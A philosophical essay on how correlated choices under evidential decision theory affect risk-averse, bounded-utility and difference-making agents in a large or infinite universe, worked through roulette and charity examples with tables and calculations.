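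One could instead keep the infinite lotteries and drop the assumption about improving every part of them. Russell and Isaacs argue that this is hard to justify if one accepts the same assumption for finitely many parts. The usual argument for the finite version is that people who violate it choose strategies that are sure to turn out worse than another available strategy, and Lin chose such a strategy. Questions with infinitely many possible answers are also ordinary. For example, no finite list covers everything someone might see when she looks out of the window.

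Christiano thinks giving up unbounded utilities is by far the easiest solution, though he admits that people may not be able to choose how they feel about extreme outcomes.

### Finitely many copies or infinitely many

Wilkinson considers a simpler uncertainty, which matters most for risk-averse agents. Suppose the number of correlated agents is finite with probability *p* and infinite with probability 1 − *p*. A risk-averse donor may prefer Charity A to Charity B if there are only a few donors like her. If there are infinitely many, and their gifts succeed or fail independently, choosing Charity B makes the world infinitely better according to Expansionism, the principle that compares totals over ever larger regions. By choosing Charity A, she gives up a 1 − *p* chance of an infinite gain for an advantage that is at most finite.

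If her utility is bounded, the infinite branch need not decide her choice. Suppose she has no copies in the finite branch, and let saving one person there count for 1. Charity A's advantage over Charity B in that branch is then at most 1, because Charity B can't do worse than save nobody. If she assigns utility *G* to the infinite gain, she can choose Charity A only if *p* × 1 is at least (1 − *p*) × *G*, so *G* can be at most *p* ÷ (1 − *p*).

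| Probability of infinitely many copies | Most that the infinite gain can count for, in sure rescues |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 9 |
| 0.01 | 99 |
| 0.001 | 999 |
| 1 in a million | about 1 million |
| 1 in a trillion | about 1 trillion |

At a probability of 0.1, she must treat infinitely many extra rescues as no more important than nine. Wilkinson says a theory that permits resistance at 0.5 or even 0.1 would have bizarre implications elsewhere. Beckstead and Thomas (2023) give an example in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*. Suppose value has a ceiling, and ten billion years of happy life are already extremely close to it. One coin toss offers ten billion happy years on heads and an hour of misery on tails. Another offers 10⁸⁰ happy years on heads and an hour and one second of misery on tails. Someone whose values have that ceiling should choose the first, because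 the extra second of misery outweighs a 10⁷⁰-fold increase in happy life.

*G* could also be small because the ceiling applies to all the value in the world, and an infinite world is close to that ceiling whichever charity she chooses. But then her reason to help people nearby depends on how much good exists far away. Beckstead and Thomas find it implausible that greatly improving the lives of hundreds of millions of people in extreme poverty could have only trivial value because things went well in remote galaxies long ago.

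The other way to resist is to ignore the infinite branch because it is unlikely. In Lara Buchak's theory of risk, an agent converts each probability into a decision weight. If her utility is unbounded, any positive weight on the infinite branch makes her choose Charity B, so to resist, she must give it a weight of exactly zero. If the branch has a probability of 0.1, she would then give up nothing for a 10% chance of saving a billion people. There would also be a sharp break at the cut-off where the weight drops to zero. Creating 10⁸⁰ good lives with a probability just below the cut-off would be no better than creating one with a probability just above it.

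Wilkinson concludes that the infinite branch should still prevail at probabilities of 0.01 or 0.001. He argues less for this than for 0.5 and 0.1, but the table supports him. Counting infinitely many rescues as only 999 seems too low, and few people would ignore a one-in-a-thousand chance of saving a billion lives. Resisting the infinite branch looks much more reasonable at one in a trillion, where it requires only that an infinite gain count for no more than a trillion rescues and is hardly different from declining Charity T.

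It is not obvious how unlikely infinitely many copies must be before the donor can reasonably choose Charity A, but a bounded utility function at least sets a threshold. If an infinite gain counts for as much as a million rescues, she must choose Charity B when the probability of infinitely many copies is above about one in a million, and may choose Charity A below that. If her utility is unbounded and she gives every probability some weight, she must choose Charity B however small that probability is. Beckstead and Thomas call this infinity obsession. They imagine our descendants spending nearly everything they have on looking for infinite value, even though they are almost certain it is impossible and could have built a utopia instead.

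The high rows of the table matter more to the donor's actual choice than the low ones. Several leading cosmological theories imply an infinite universe, and Wilkinson suspects that a reasonable person should think it more likely than not that at least one of them is right about this. Someone much more sceptical than he is could still have a credence well above 0.001.

### Caring less about each life in a larger universe

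Christiano's own solution is to let a universe's value grow more slowly than its size. He thinks a universe of 10³⁰ people might matter only slightly more than an equally simple one of 10²⁰, or twice as much, but he can't believe that it matters ten billion times as much. Within a single universe, though, he thinks twice as much flourishing is close to twice as good.

With this discount, a tiny probability no longer decides the donor's choice about the water supply. Suppose the huge universe has 10³⁰ times as many people as the small one but matters only twice as much overall. Each life in it then counts for 2 × 10⁻³⁰ of a life in the small universe. Following the general argument in the huge universe saves 2 × 10²⁸ expected lives, which together count for 0.04 of a life in the small one. She should use the quirk unless she is more than about 99.5% sure that the universe is huge. Without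 the discount, she would follow the general argument even if the probability of a huge universe were only 4 × 10⁻²⁸.

The discount has to be severe enough that value levels off as universes grow, or the divergence returns. If value rose with the square root of population, for example, a universe of 3↑↑↑3 people would still dominate her decisions, even if it were 2¹⁰⁰⁰ times less likely than ours.

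Such a discount can also make people act as if the world were smaller than the evidence suggests. Armstrong describes a bet offered to an average utilitarian, who cares about the average benefit per person. One coupon pays £1 if an event occurs that would ensure humanity's survival, and another pays £1 if an unrelated event of equal probability occurs. Suppose each event has a probability of 1/2, and survival would multiply the total number of humans by a thousand. The average utilitarian values the second coupon about 500 times as much as the first, because the first pays only when there are so many people that £1 barely raises the average. She therefore bets as if she expected extinction, although she is only discounting payoffs in a world with more people.

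The discount reduces the value of every life in a universe by the same factor, so once the donor knows how large the universe is, it doesn't affect which charity she should choose. It does affect how much she thinks each life matters. Suppose astronomers discover that the universe has ten billion times as many people as she believed, and she thinks a universe of that size matters only twice as much overall. Saving her neighbour's life then matters one five-billionth as much as she thought, although her neighbour has just as much to lose. Christiano accepts that he cares less about each life in a larger universe, which Soares finds counter-intuitive.

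## The argument that correlated choice makes risk-averse agents risk-neutral

A risk-neutral donor prefers Charity B to Charity A whether she has no copies or a trillion. A risk-averse donor may prefer Charity A, because Charity B has a 99% chance of saving nobody. Wilkinson argues that she can't keep this preference if she accepts EDT and the universe is large enough. Choosing Charity B is evidence that a great many other donors choose it too. Over that many gambles, the successes and failures average out, which leaves hardly any risk for her to avoid, however much she dislikes it.

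His main example is the choice between saving one person for certain and spinning the roulette wheel for a 1 in 37 chance of saving 38. Spinning saves 38/37 people on average, or about 1.027, so a risk-neutral agent only slightly prefers it.

### Two ways to be risk-averse

How many copies it takes to change a risk-averse agent's choice depends on what makes her risk-averse. In expected utility theory, she ranks options by

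EU = *p*₁ × *u*(*v*₁) + *p*₂ × *u*(*v*₂) + …,

where *p*₁ is the probability of an outcome with value *v*₁, and so on. The function *u* measures how much an outcome counts in her decisions, which need not be proportional to its moral value. If she is risk-averse, *u* is concave, meaning that each extra life adds less utility than the one before. The square-root function, which makes the certain rescue worth 1 and the spin only about 0.17, is an example.

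Lara Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility (REU) theory lets an agent be cautious even if every life adds the same utility. She lists the possible utilities from worst to best as *u*₁, *u*₂, *u*₃ and so on, and calculates

REU = *u*₁ + *r*(*P*₂) × (*u*₂ − *u*₁) + *r*(*P*₃) × (*u*₃ − *u*₂) + …,

where *P*₂ is the probability of getting at least *u*₂, *P*₃ the probability of getting at least *u*₃, and so on. In other words, she starts with the worst result and adds each possible improvement, weighted by a risk function *r* of its probability. The function never decreases, and it gives impossibility a weight of 0 and certainty a weight of 1. If *r*(*p*) = *p*², an improvement with a probability of one half gets a weight of only a quarter. The spin's worst result is that nobody lives, and the improvement to 38 lives has a probability of 1/37, so the spin's REU is 38 × (1/37)², or about 0.028.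 The certain rescue again scores 1.

The square-root agent and the *p*² agent are equally cautious about a single spin, which each would trade for any sure good worth more than 0.028 of a life. But they respond very differently to repeated spins.

### The long run of a single life

Wilkinson's argument adapts an older one about the many risky choices one person makes. The economist Paul Samuelson once offered a colleague an even chance of winning $200 or losing $100. The colleague refused, but said he would accept a hundred such bets, because he would then be almost certain to come out ahead. Samuelson showed that if someone maximises expected utility and would refuse the single bet at every level of wealth the series might bring him to, he must also refuse the series. Whatever he had won or lost after 99 bets, he would rather skip the hundredth, so he prefers 99 bets to 100. By the same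 reasoning he prefers 98 to 99, and so on down to none.

REU theory can make sense of the colleague's choices. If *r*(*p*) = *p*² and every dollar adds the same utility, one bet is worth −$25 to him, two are worth −$12.50, and three are worth about $9. He should therefore refuse one or two bets but accept three or more.

Thoma (2019), in *Risk Aversion and the Long Run*, argues that this apparent success undermines the theory. People repeatedly choose how to travel to work, where to eat and which charity to support. Thoma assumes that a rational agent considers all these choices together and is resolute, meaning that she picks the best plan for the whole series and sticks to it. Such an agent treats small gambles almost as if she had no risk function. If she may instead group her choices however she likes, the same risk function can lead her to accept or refuse a bet depending on how she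 groups them, so it no longer describes a steady attitude to risk.

Zhao makes the moral version of the argument in *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value*. Suppose a disease has infected 1,000 people. One response has an even chance of saving all of them or none, and another is certain to save 400. Over 100 such outbreaks, the risky response has only a 2.8% chance of failing to save more people in total than the safe one. Zhao argues that all but extraordinarily risk-averse agents would want people to choose the option with the higher expected value throughout a long series of independent decisions. The decisions can differ, as long as none has far higher stakes than the others.

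Wilkinson, in *Can risk aversion survive the long run?*, agrees that repetition often favours the risky option but thinks this leaves plenty of room for risk aversion. A person makes a limited number of decisions, and the most important may come only once, like Harry Truman's decision about using nuclear weapons or Norman Borlaug's to research new breeds of wheat. An agent who isn't resolute may also choose safer options near the end of her life, when she has few choices left over which risks can average out.

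EDT removes these limits. The repetitions happen elsewhere, and an agent's present choice is evidence about all of them at once, so she doesn't need a long life or a plan she might later want to abandon. Her last decision has as many copies as her first. A president deciding whether to start a war has copies facing equally high stakes, so no single decision outweighs the rest.

EDT also removes the need for one of Zhao's moral premises, rule consequentialism, which says that each person should follow the rule that would be best if everyone followed it. Zhao uses this premise to get from one agent's decisions to everyone's. An agent could object that other people will do as they please, and that she prefers the safe option whatever they choose. Zhao replies that she has no grounds for exempting herself from a rule she wants everyone else to follow. An evidential decision theorist can't raise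 this objection, because if she plays safe, she should expect similar agents to play safe too.

### The argument with finitely many copies

Wilkinson's argument has five premises:

1. An agent should judge each option by the probabilities she would have if she chose it, as EDT says.
2. The moral value of the world is the sum of the value of everything in it, and distant value counts as much as nearby value.
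3. A great many agents elsewhere face similar choices, and more of them are correlated with her than anti-correlated.
4. Their gambles succeed or fail independently, or nearly so when the agents are far apart.
5. By the law of large numbers, the average result of many independent gambles approaches the expected value of one.

The first two premises imply that she should compare world-level prospects instead of local gambles. The third and fourth imply that each world-level prospect is roughly her own option repeated many times. The fifth then implies that, as the number of repetitions grows, the option with the higher expected value becomes ever more likely to produce more total value.

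The table shows how this works in the roulette example if all the agents choose alike. The last two columns show what each spin is worth to the two risk-averse agents, measured in guaranteed rescues. Each agent prefers the spins when its number is above 1.

| Agents choosing alike | Chance that the spins save more people | Worth of each spin if *u*(*v*) = √*v* | Worth of each spin if *r*(*p*) = *p*² |
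|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7% | 0.028 | 0.028 |
| 10 | 24% | 0.24 | 0.22 |
| 100 | 51% | 0.90 | 0.69 |
| 1,000 | 53% | 1.018 | 0.917 |
| 10,000 | 66% | 1.026 | 0.992 |
| 100,000 | 92% | 1.027 | 1.016 |
| 1 million | over 99.99% | 1.027 | 1.024 |

The square-root agent switches to the spins once about 360 agents make the same choice, and the *p*² agent switches once about 16,500 do. Wilkinson illustrates the argument with 1,000 repetitions, which is enough to make the square-root agent switch but not the *p*² agent.

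The *p*² agent's threshold is easy to derive. The probability that one set of spins saves at least a given number of people, squared, is the probability that two independent sets both do. Her REU is therefore the average result of the worse of two sets. If *m* spins succeed on average, the worse set falls short of *m* by about 0.5565 × √*m*. The certain rescues would save 37*m* people, so she prefers the spins when

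38 × (*m* − 0.5565 × √*m*) > 37*m*.

This is true when *m* is above about 447, which takes about 16,500 spins.

The square-root agent switches much sooner because she becomes less cautious as the total rises. If her total included about 330 people who would live whatever she did, she would choose even a single spin over a certain rescue.

The table counts only the value of these rescues, but the real world contains far more than the equivalent of 330 lives. A square-root agent who applied her utility function to the whole world would therefore choose the spin even if she had no copies. Value that is certain to exist doesn't affect the *p*² agent's choice, but uncertainty about the rest of the world also makes her more willing to choose the spin. She would choose a single spin if the number of lives saved elsewhere varied independently with a standard deviation of more than about 400.

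Wilkinson mentions such background uncertainty only as a further reason for risk neutrality. But it also applies to causal decision theorists, so EDT may not be what makes agents who care about the world's total value nearly risk-neutral. EDT matters more to agents who are risk-averse only about the good that depends on their own choice. Under CDT, that is the good done by one rescue attempt, while under EDT it includes the good done by every correlated agent's attempt.

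Copies also make long shots more attractive to the two risk-averse agents. Even acting alone, each would give up a certain rescue for a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving more people, but only if that number exceeded a trillion trillion. Charity T offers the same odds of saving only 10 trillion people, so both agents refuse it when they consider only their own gifts. If about 110 billion agents choose alike, both accept it, although there is then only about a 10% chance that any of the gifts will save anyone.

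### Disagreements that survive

For any finite number of copies, some risk-averse agents will still disagree with risk-neutral ones. For each theory, Wilkinson identifies three conditions under which this happens.

| | Expected utility | Risk-weighted expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| Too few copies | *u* curves too steeply for that number | *r* curves too steeply for that number |
| Equal expected values | The safer option stays better | The safer option stays better |
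| Attitudes that repetition doesn't change | Constant absolute risk aversion, as with exponential utility | A jump in *r* at or near certainty |

The number of copies needed to meet the first condition has no upper limit. With *r*(*p*) = *p*¹⁰, an agent would need about 120,000 copies to choose the spins, and a more cautious agent would need more. The number also rises as the options' expected values get closer. In the long-run paper, Wilkinson compares curing one person of blindness for certain with a 1 in 100 chance of curing 101. The square-root agent switches to the gamble after about 2,540 repetitions, and the *p*² agent after about 320,000. Wilkinson gives 11 for the *p*² agent, but for that agent the gamble repeated 11 times has an REU of about 1.1, while 11 certain cures have an REU of 11.

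For the second condition, suppose a winning spin of the roulette wheel saves 37 people instead of 38. A spin then saves one person on average, as many as the certain rescue. Any number of spins has the same expected total as the same number of certain rescues, but the actual total is less predictable. Both risk-averse agents therefore prefer the certain rescues, whether there are ten copies or 10³⁰.

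The third condition covers agents who are as cautious about a long series of gambles as about a single one. Suppose an agent values certainty for its own sake, so that *r*(*p*) is 0.9 × *p* for every probability below 1, but *r*(1) is 1. In the original example, each spin is worth 0.9 × 38/37 to her, or about 0.92 of a certain rescue, however many agents spin.

Under expected utility theory, this third group is larger than Wilkinson's theorem implies. The theorem covers every agent whose absolute risk aversion, a standard measure of reluctance to gamble at a given level of value, strictly rises or falls as value increases. But an agent with *u*(*v*) = −(*e*^(−*v*) + *e*^(−2*v*)) has strictly falling absolute risk aversion and still prefers the certain rescues for every finite number of copies.

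In a finite universe, correlated choice pushes many risk-averse agents towards risk neutrality but doesn't make all of them risk-neutral. Wilkinson concedes this and relies on an infinite universe for the stronger conclusion.

### Infinitely many copies

A result that holds for every finite number of copies may not hold for infinitely many. Wilkinson compares this to repeatedly doubling a square's width and halving its height. The area stays the same after any finite number of steps, but a shape with infinite width and no height is a line. With infinitely many copies, both options also save infinitely many people in total, so we can't rank them by ordinary arithmetic.

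He compares the two worlds using Expansionism, which adds up the differences in value between them at every point within a distance *R* of a starting point in space and time. One world is better if, for every starting point, this sum is positive at all distances beyond some limit. The worlds are equally good if, for every starting point, the sum is exactly zero at all distances beyond some limit.

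Expansionism resembles Expected Catching Up, the principle that MacAskill and colleagues used for the Evidentialist's Wager, but it compares outcomes rather than expected values. Anyone who adopts Expected Catching Up has already accepted a form of risk neutrality. Expansionism leaves open how an agent should treat risk, so Wilkinson can use it without assuming his conclusion.

If everyone spins the original wheel instead of making the certain rescue, the spins save *n*/37 more people on average in a region with *n* agents, with a standard deviation of about 6.2 × √*n*. Among 10,000 agents, the average lead is only 270 lives and the standard deviation is 616, so the spins could easily save fewer people. Among 100 million agents, the average lead is 2.7 million and the standard deviation is about 62,000. The average lead grows faster than the standard deviation, and the strong law of large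 numbers implies that, with probability 1, the spins eventually get ahead and stay ahead as the region grows. Expansionism then implies that the world with the spins is better than the world with the certain rescues.

The argument also works with weaker correlations. If an agent's choice only slightly raises the probability that others choose as she does, the average lead per agent is smaller, but the total lead still grows without limit with the number of agents.

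A risk-averse agent now has no reason to choose the certain rescue, because the other option leads to a better world with probability 1. She needs to accept only a principle that Wilkinson (2020), in *Infinite aggregation and risk*, calls Guaranteed Betterness: if every possible outcome of one option is better than every possible outcome of another, the first option is better. Both expected utility theory and REU theory are consistent with this principle.

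Wilkinson defends the principle with the case of a new energy source that would bring a finite benefit, followed by pollution that does infinite harm. Nobody knows when the benefit will arrive. Each person has a positive expected gain, but every possible outcome is worse overall than doing without the energy. A rule based only on each person's expected gain recommends using the energy source. Wilkinson rejects that rule because a decision theory should help us get what we ultimately care about, and this rule recommends a choice that is sure to make the world worse.

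Zhao points out that an event with probability 1 is not certain to happen. Every roulette wheel in an infinite universe could miss, though this has probability zero. Strictly speaking, Guaranteed Betterness doesn't apply, since one possible outcome of the spins is worse. But an agent who follows either theory gives no weight to an event with probability zero. Even the agent who values certainty for its own sake gives probability 1 its full weight, so she prefers infinitely many spins even though she would refuse any finite number.

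The result is different when the options have equal expected value. If the wheel rescues 37 people, each success puts the spins 36 lives further ahead, and each failure puts them one life further behind. These changes average out to zero, so as the region grows, the lead follows a recurrent random walk, which returns to zero again and again with probability 1. Neither world stays ahead permanently, so Expansionism doesn't rank either one as better. It doesn't rank them as equally good either, because the lead never stays at zero.

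The two options are therefore incomparable, whereas a risk-neutral agent would normally call them equally good. Wilkinson regards this verdict as weaker than the risk-neutral one but not in conflict with it. Even so, the risk-averse agent can no longer say that the safer option is better, which she could say with any finite number of copies.

Expansionism is controversial. Like Expected Catching Up, it conflicts with the Pareto principle, because its verdicts can change when people merely swap places. Relativity is another problem, because how remote in time an event is depends on the observer. *Aggregation in an infinite, relativistic universe* describes this problem as about as serious as the original one of comparing infinite totals. Someone who rejects Expansionism can still accept the finite argument, but then the exceptions apply again.

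### Accepting risk neutrality or rejecting EDT

Someone committed to EDT can treat the argument as a reason to maximise expected value in moral decisions, while someone who finds that absurd can treat it as a reason to reject EDT. Wilkinson doesn't say which conclusion to draw.

The case against EDT is weaker than it looks. People who prefer the certain rescue usually imagine that nobody will live if the wheel misses. But an evidential decision theorist with enough copies expects the spins to save about 38 people for every 37 saved by certain rescues, and she can be almost sure that the spins will save more in total, so the certain rescue is no longer the safer option. Intuitions about a single gamble are poor evidence against EDT here, because under EDT she is evaluating many gambles together.

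The intuition is stronger when it is about the particular person in the water. An agent who spins the wheel leaves that person's life to chance, and will probably save nobody herself, because of what she expects other agents to do, even though she can't affect them. This is troubling mainly because she gives so much weight to evidence about distant agents. A risk-neutral critic could make the same complaint about a donor who passes up ten certain rescues in her own town because choosing differently is evidence of more rescues far away.

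Rejecting EDT may not be enough to preserve risk aversion. If a causal decision theorist applies her attitude to risk to the value of the whole world, background value and uncertainty can make her choose the spin too. To keep preferring the certain rescue, she may have to care specifically about the good she causes.

Wilkinson also considers the view that distant events matter less than nearby ones. Counting every distant life at a thousandth of a nearby one isn't enough, since infinitely many of them would still outweigh everything nearby. Christiano's proposal that each life counts for less in a larger universe doesn't help these two agents either, because it shrinks the value of both options in the same proportion and leaves the spins just as likely to turn out better.

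To preserve her preference in an infinite universe, the agent has to discount more distant copies so steeply that their total weight is finite. Suppose she ranks them by distance and counts each one half as much as the one before. Infinitely many copies then average out risk only as well as three equally weighted agents would. If she counts each copy 1% less than the one before, the equivalent number is 199, and both risk-averse agents still choose the certain rescue. If she counts each copy only 0.01% less, the number is about 20,000, and both choose the spins.

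Even the 1% discount makes a rescue by the agent's thousandth-nearest copy count less than one twenty-thousandth as much as her own. Wilkinson thinks such a view is hard to defend. Most people accept that we owe more to our friends and families than to strangers, but this doesn't explain why a stranger in one galaxy should matter less than a stranger in another.

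## What happens to agents whose utility is bounded or capped

The square-root agent and the *p*² agent switch to the roulette wheel once enough others choose the same way. Bounded utility limits how much the lives saved can count, which neither of these agents does. Whether an agent with bounded utility also switches depends on the shape of her utility function and on what it measures.

Suppose again that each agent can rescue one person for certain or spin a wheel for a 1 in 37 chance of rescuing 38. All the agents choose alike, and their spins are independent. The table shows what six agents with different limits would choose, counting only the value of these rescues.

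| What has a limit | 1 agent | 100 agents | 1 million agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| World's total, exponential utility with *c* = 10 | Certain rescue | Certain rescue | Certain rescue |
| World's total, exponential utility with *c* = 1,000 | Spin | Spin | Spin |
| World's total, flat cap at 10,000 lives | Spin | Spin | Certain rescue, barely |
| Average per agent, cap at 2 lives | Certain rescue | Spin | Spin |
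| Difference from doing nothing, cap at 10 lives | Certain rescue | Certain rescue | Certain rescue, barely |
| Difference from the certain rescue, cap at 10 lives either way | Certain rescue | Spin | Spin |

### Exponential utility

The first two agents have the utility function

*u*(*v*) = 1 − *e*^(−*v*/*c*),

where *v* is the total number of lives saved and *c* determines how quickly utility approaches its ceiling of 1. An agent with *c* = 10 gets 63% of the way there with 10 lives and more than 99% of the way with 50.

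If *n* agents make the certain rescue, the total is *n* and its utility is 1 − (*e*^(−1/*c*))^*n*. If they spin, each wheel adds either 0 or 38 to the total. The exponential of a sum is a product of exponentials, and for independent wheels the expectation of that product is the product of the expectations. The expected utility of the spins is therefore

1 − (36/37 + (1/37) × *e*^(−38/*c*))^*n*.

The spins are better if the number in the outer brackets is smaller than *e*^(−1/*c*). Raising two positive numbers to the same power doesn't change which is smaller, so the better choice is the same for every finite *n*.

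| *c* | Number raised to the power *n* for spins | Number raised to the power *n* for certain rescues | Better option, for every finite *n* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.9736 | 0.9048 | Certain rescues |
| 1,000 | 0.998992 | 0.999000 | Spins |

An agent with *c* below a boundary of about 690 chooses the certain rescues even when the law of large numbers makes the spins almost certain to save more people. With a billion agents, for example, the spins save 27 million more people on average, with a standard deviation of less than 200,000, but an agent with *c* = 10 still chooses the certain rescues.

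She would reject Charity T, which has one chance in a trillion of saving 10 trillion people, just as firmly, and so would the agent with *c* = 1,000. With 10¹⁵ donors, Charity T would save about ten times as many people as Charity A, but both agents choose Charity A to avoid the roughly 10⁻⁴³⁴ chance that every gift to Charity T fails. People adopt bounded utility so that tiny probabilities won't determine their decisions, but both agents base this decision on a far smaller probability.

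Beckstead and Thomas call a theory timid if it recommends passing up arbitrarily great gains to prevent a tiny increase in risk. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* shows how this problem arises in general when the utility of saving lives has a ceiling. There is then some number of lives such that an agent would prefer a probability *p* of saving that many to a probability 0.99 × *p* of saving any larger number. If the utility of saving *n* lives is 1 − e^(−*n*/1,000), for example, that number is only 4,606.

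Exponential utility has one advantage over other bounded functions. If *B* people elsewhere will live whatever the agent does, their lives multiply the distance from the ceiling by *e*^(−*B*/*c*) for both options, so the agent still ranks the options the same way. Uncertainty about *B* usually makes no difference either, provided *B* is independent of the gamble.

The advantage disappears if a distant event depends on the same circumstances as the gamble. Wilkinson shows this in *Egyptology and Fanaticism* by adapting Beckstead and Thomas's argument about distant galaxies. If an agent rejects fanaticism, has transitive rankings, and always prefers a higher chance of a better outcome, she must sometimes let events in ancient Egypt affect her choices today. Suppose the agent with *c* = 10 can fund one of two treatments. The first saves a billion people if one theory is true, and the second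 saves 100 people if a rival theory is true. Each theory has a probability of 0.1, and they can't both be true. She prefers the first only slightly, because saving 100 lives already brings her utility almost to its ceiling.

Now suppose that 100 ancient Egyptians survived a plague if and only if the first theory is true. Funding the first treatment still gives her a 10% chance of a good outcome, but funding the second now gives her a 20% chance, because at least 100 people live if either theory is true. So something that happened thousands of years ago leads her to switch to the second treatment, giving up a 10% chance of saving a billion people for a 10% chance of saving 100.

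### A flat cap on the world's total

The third agent counts every life equally until the total reaches 10,000 and gives no weight to any lives beyond that.

| Agents choosing alike | Utility of certain rescues | Expected utility of spins |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 102.7 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,027 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 9,867 |
| 11,000 | 10,000 | 9,995 |
| 20,000 | 10,000 | Less than 10⁻³⁰ below 10,000 |

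Well below the cap, she is risk-neutral. Near it, she becomes risk-averse, because saving people beyond the cap adds no utility to make up for the risk of falling short. Far above it, both options are almost sure to reach the cap, so she is nearly indifferent. With 20,000 agents, she would give up the certain rescue for almost any other reason.

Exponential utility leads to the same indifference. With *c* = 1,000 and a million agents, both options are within 10⁻⁴³⁴ of the ceiling. The agent's ranking of the options never changes, but the difference in utility between them is almost zero.

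She is also indifferent to whether she helps at all. If 40,000 agents are correlated with her and half of them stay at home, the total still passes 10,000. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy asks whether saving one person's life counts for less because you have already saved two others. In a large world, this agent must say it counts for almost nothing, because strangers she will never meet have probably saved enough people already. A higher cap would help only if there were too few correlated agents to reach it.

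### A cap on the average per agent

The fourth agent divides the number of lives saved by the number of agents who face the choice, and counts any average above 2 as 2. If she is alone, the certain rescue is worth 1 to her. The spin is worth only 2/37, or about 0.054, because her cap removes most of the value of winning.

As the number of agents grows, the average result of the spins settles near 38/37, or about 1.027, and rarely rises as high as 2. The cap then has almost no effect, and she prefers the spins once there are about 95 agents. With enough agents, any cap above both averages leads to the risk-neutral choice. If her cap were below 1, the certain rescue would always reach it and the spins would reach it more and more reliably as the number of agents grew, so she would prefer the certain rescue by an ever smaller margin.

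Such a cap doesn't stop her from choosing Charity T. Suppose it is set at 100 lives per donor. Charity T saves 10 people per donor on average, well below the cap, so with 10¹⁵ donors she chooses it over Charity A. She switches to it when there are just over 10 billion donors, which gives a 1% chance that at least one gift will succeed. A success is then worth 100 times as much to her as Charity A's certain rescues. She would not accept a lower chance, because the cap keeps any outcome from being worth more.

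### A cap on the difference one makes

A limit may seem more natural if it applies to what the agent accomplishes and not to how well the world is doing. St. Jules, in *Better difference-making views*, discusses people who are risk-averse about the difference they make. Such a person picks a default option, usually doing nothing, and maximises the expectation of

*u*(value if she acts − value under the default).

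She subtracts the value in remote galaxies and in ancient Egypt from both sides, so it can't affect her choice.

A causal decision theorist can stay cautious in a universe of any size, because the difference her choice makes depends on a single spin. Someone who wants to count her copies can't rely on this reasoning.

An evidential decision theorist who expects her copies to do nothing if she does nothing must count everyone's rescues in the difference between acting and doing nothing. Suppose she caps that difference at 10 lives. If at least ten agents choose alike, certain rescues are sure to reach the cap. The spins reach it if any wheel wins, and the probability of that is 24% with ten agents and 94% with a hundred. Further wins add nothing, because the first winner's 38 rescues already exceed the cap. She therefore prefers the certain rescues for every finite number of agents.

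This can lead her to turn down much larger expected benefits. If a trillion donors choose Charity T, they save 10 trillion people on average but have a 37% chance of saving nobody. She chooses Charity A, which saves a trillion people for certain. With 10¹⁵ donors, she still prefers Charity A, though by a margin too small to matter.

The result changes if her default is the certain rescue. Suppose she compares how many lives the spins save with how many the certain rescue saves, and caps the difference at 10 in either direction. With a hundred agents, the spins have a 51% chance of saving more lives, and the difference is at least 10 lives either way, so she chooses the spins. With a million agents, the chance is over 99.99%. Reliability still matters most, but here it means being likely to save more lives than the certain rescue, and the law of large numbers makes the spins almost certain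 to do so when there are enough agents.

It is hard to see why so much should depend on the choice of default. St. Jules objects that someone who cares only about consequences has no reason to treat doing nothing as special. St. Jules also reports a related complaint from Hilary Greaves and colleagues that caring about the difference one makes is partly egoistic.

Difference-making can also discourage action when nothing favours inaction. Suppose acting and not acting are equally likely to lead to a tornado through unforeseeable effects, but would do so in different circumstances. Acting might then cause a tornado or prevent one. An agent who is risk-averse about the difference she makes gives the possible harm more weight than the possible benefit, so she does not act, even if acting would also bring a small additional benefit.

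One of several repairs St. Jules suggests is an S-shaped utility function, which flattens out for large harms as well as large benefits. Causing a tornado and preventing one then cancel out, and the agent gives less weight to extreme outcomes of either kind. The agent who caps the difference from the certain rescue at 10 lives in either direction uses a simple version of this function.

Another fix is to treat every option as the default in turn, but this can make a cautious agent favour long shots. For example, an agent might have to choose between saving one person for certain and a one-in-a-million chance of saving a million. If the long shot is the default, the certain rescue has a one-in-a-million chance of saving 999,999 fewer lives than the default. With a function that is concave throughout, such as 1 − *e*^(−*x*), that possible shortfall outweighs everything else.

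### Ignoring tiny probabilities

Some opponents of fanaticism would treat sufficiently small probabilities as zero. The rule gives a different verdict on a world-level prospect than on a local gamble. If each gift succeeds independently with probability *p*, all *n* of them fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

This is about *n* × *p* while that product is small, and it approaches 1 once *n* far exceeds 1/*p*. For Charity T, *p* is 10⁻¹².

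| Donors choosing alike | Chance that at least one gift to Charity T succeeds |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in a trillion |
| 1 million | 1 in a million |
| 1 billion | 0.1% |
| 1 trillion | 63% |
| 10 trillion | 99.995% |
| 10¹⁵ | All but certain |

A donor who ignores probabilities below one in a million can dismiss Charity T if she is alone. With slightly more than a million correlated donors, she can no longer dismiss it. If she is otherwise risk-neutral, she chooses it, although it will almost certainly save nobody anywhere. With far more than a trillion donors, the probability that it succeeds somewhere is no longer tiny.

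The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions a familiar objection to the rule: small probabilities add up over many choices, so someone who always ignores them can end up accepting a large chance of disaster. Under EDT, the same problem can arise from a single choice, if it is correlated with the choices of many other agents. If a trillion factory owners each ignore an independent one-in-a-trillion risk of a fatal explosion, there is a 63% chance of an explosion somewhere. A causal decision theorist can reply that only her own factory's risk is relevant to her decision, but an owner who follows EDT has to consider the risk at all the factories.

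In a large world, it is also important to specify which probabilities the rule covers. If 10²⁴ donors choose Charity T, about a trillion gifts succeed, but no exact number of successes has a probability above about four in ten million. A donor who ignored every outcome less likely than one in a million would therefore ignore every possible number of successes. She could instead consider how likely the gifts are to save at least a given number of people. According to the encyclopedia, even refined rules of this type are vulnerable to money pumps, series of trades that leave someone worse off for certain.

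The intuition behind the rule may not be very reliable either. Wilkinson cites a finding that jurors are as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a one-in-100 chance of a false match as on evidence with a one-in-a-million chance. If people barely distinguish between those probabilities, their feeling that one in a trillion is negligible may not reflect a considered view about risk.

### Long shots for one donor and for the world

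A donor who gives to Charity T will almost certainly save nobody herself, which makes her choice look fanatical. Whether it is fanatical in terms of the outcome for the whole world depends on how many others there are whose choices are correlated with hers.

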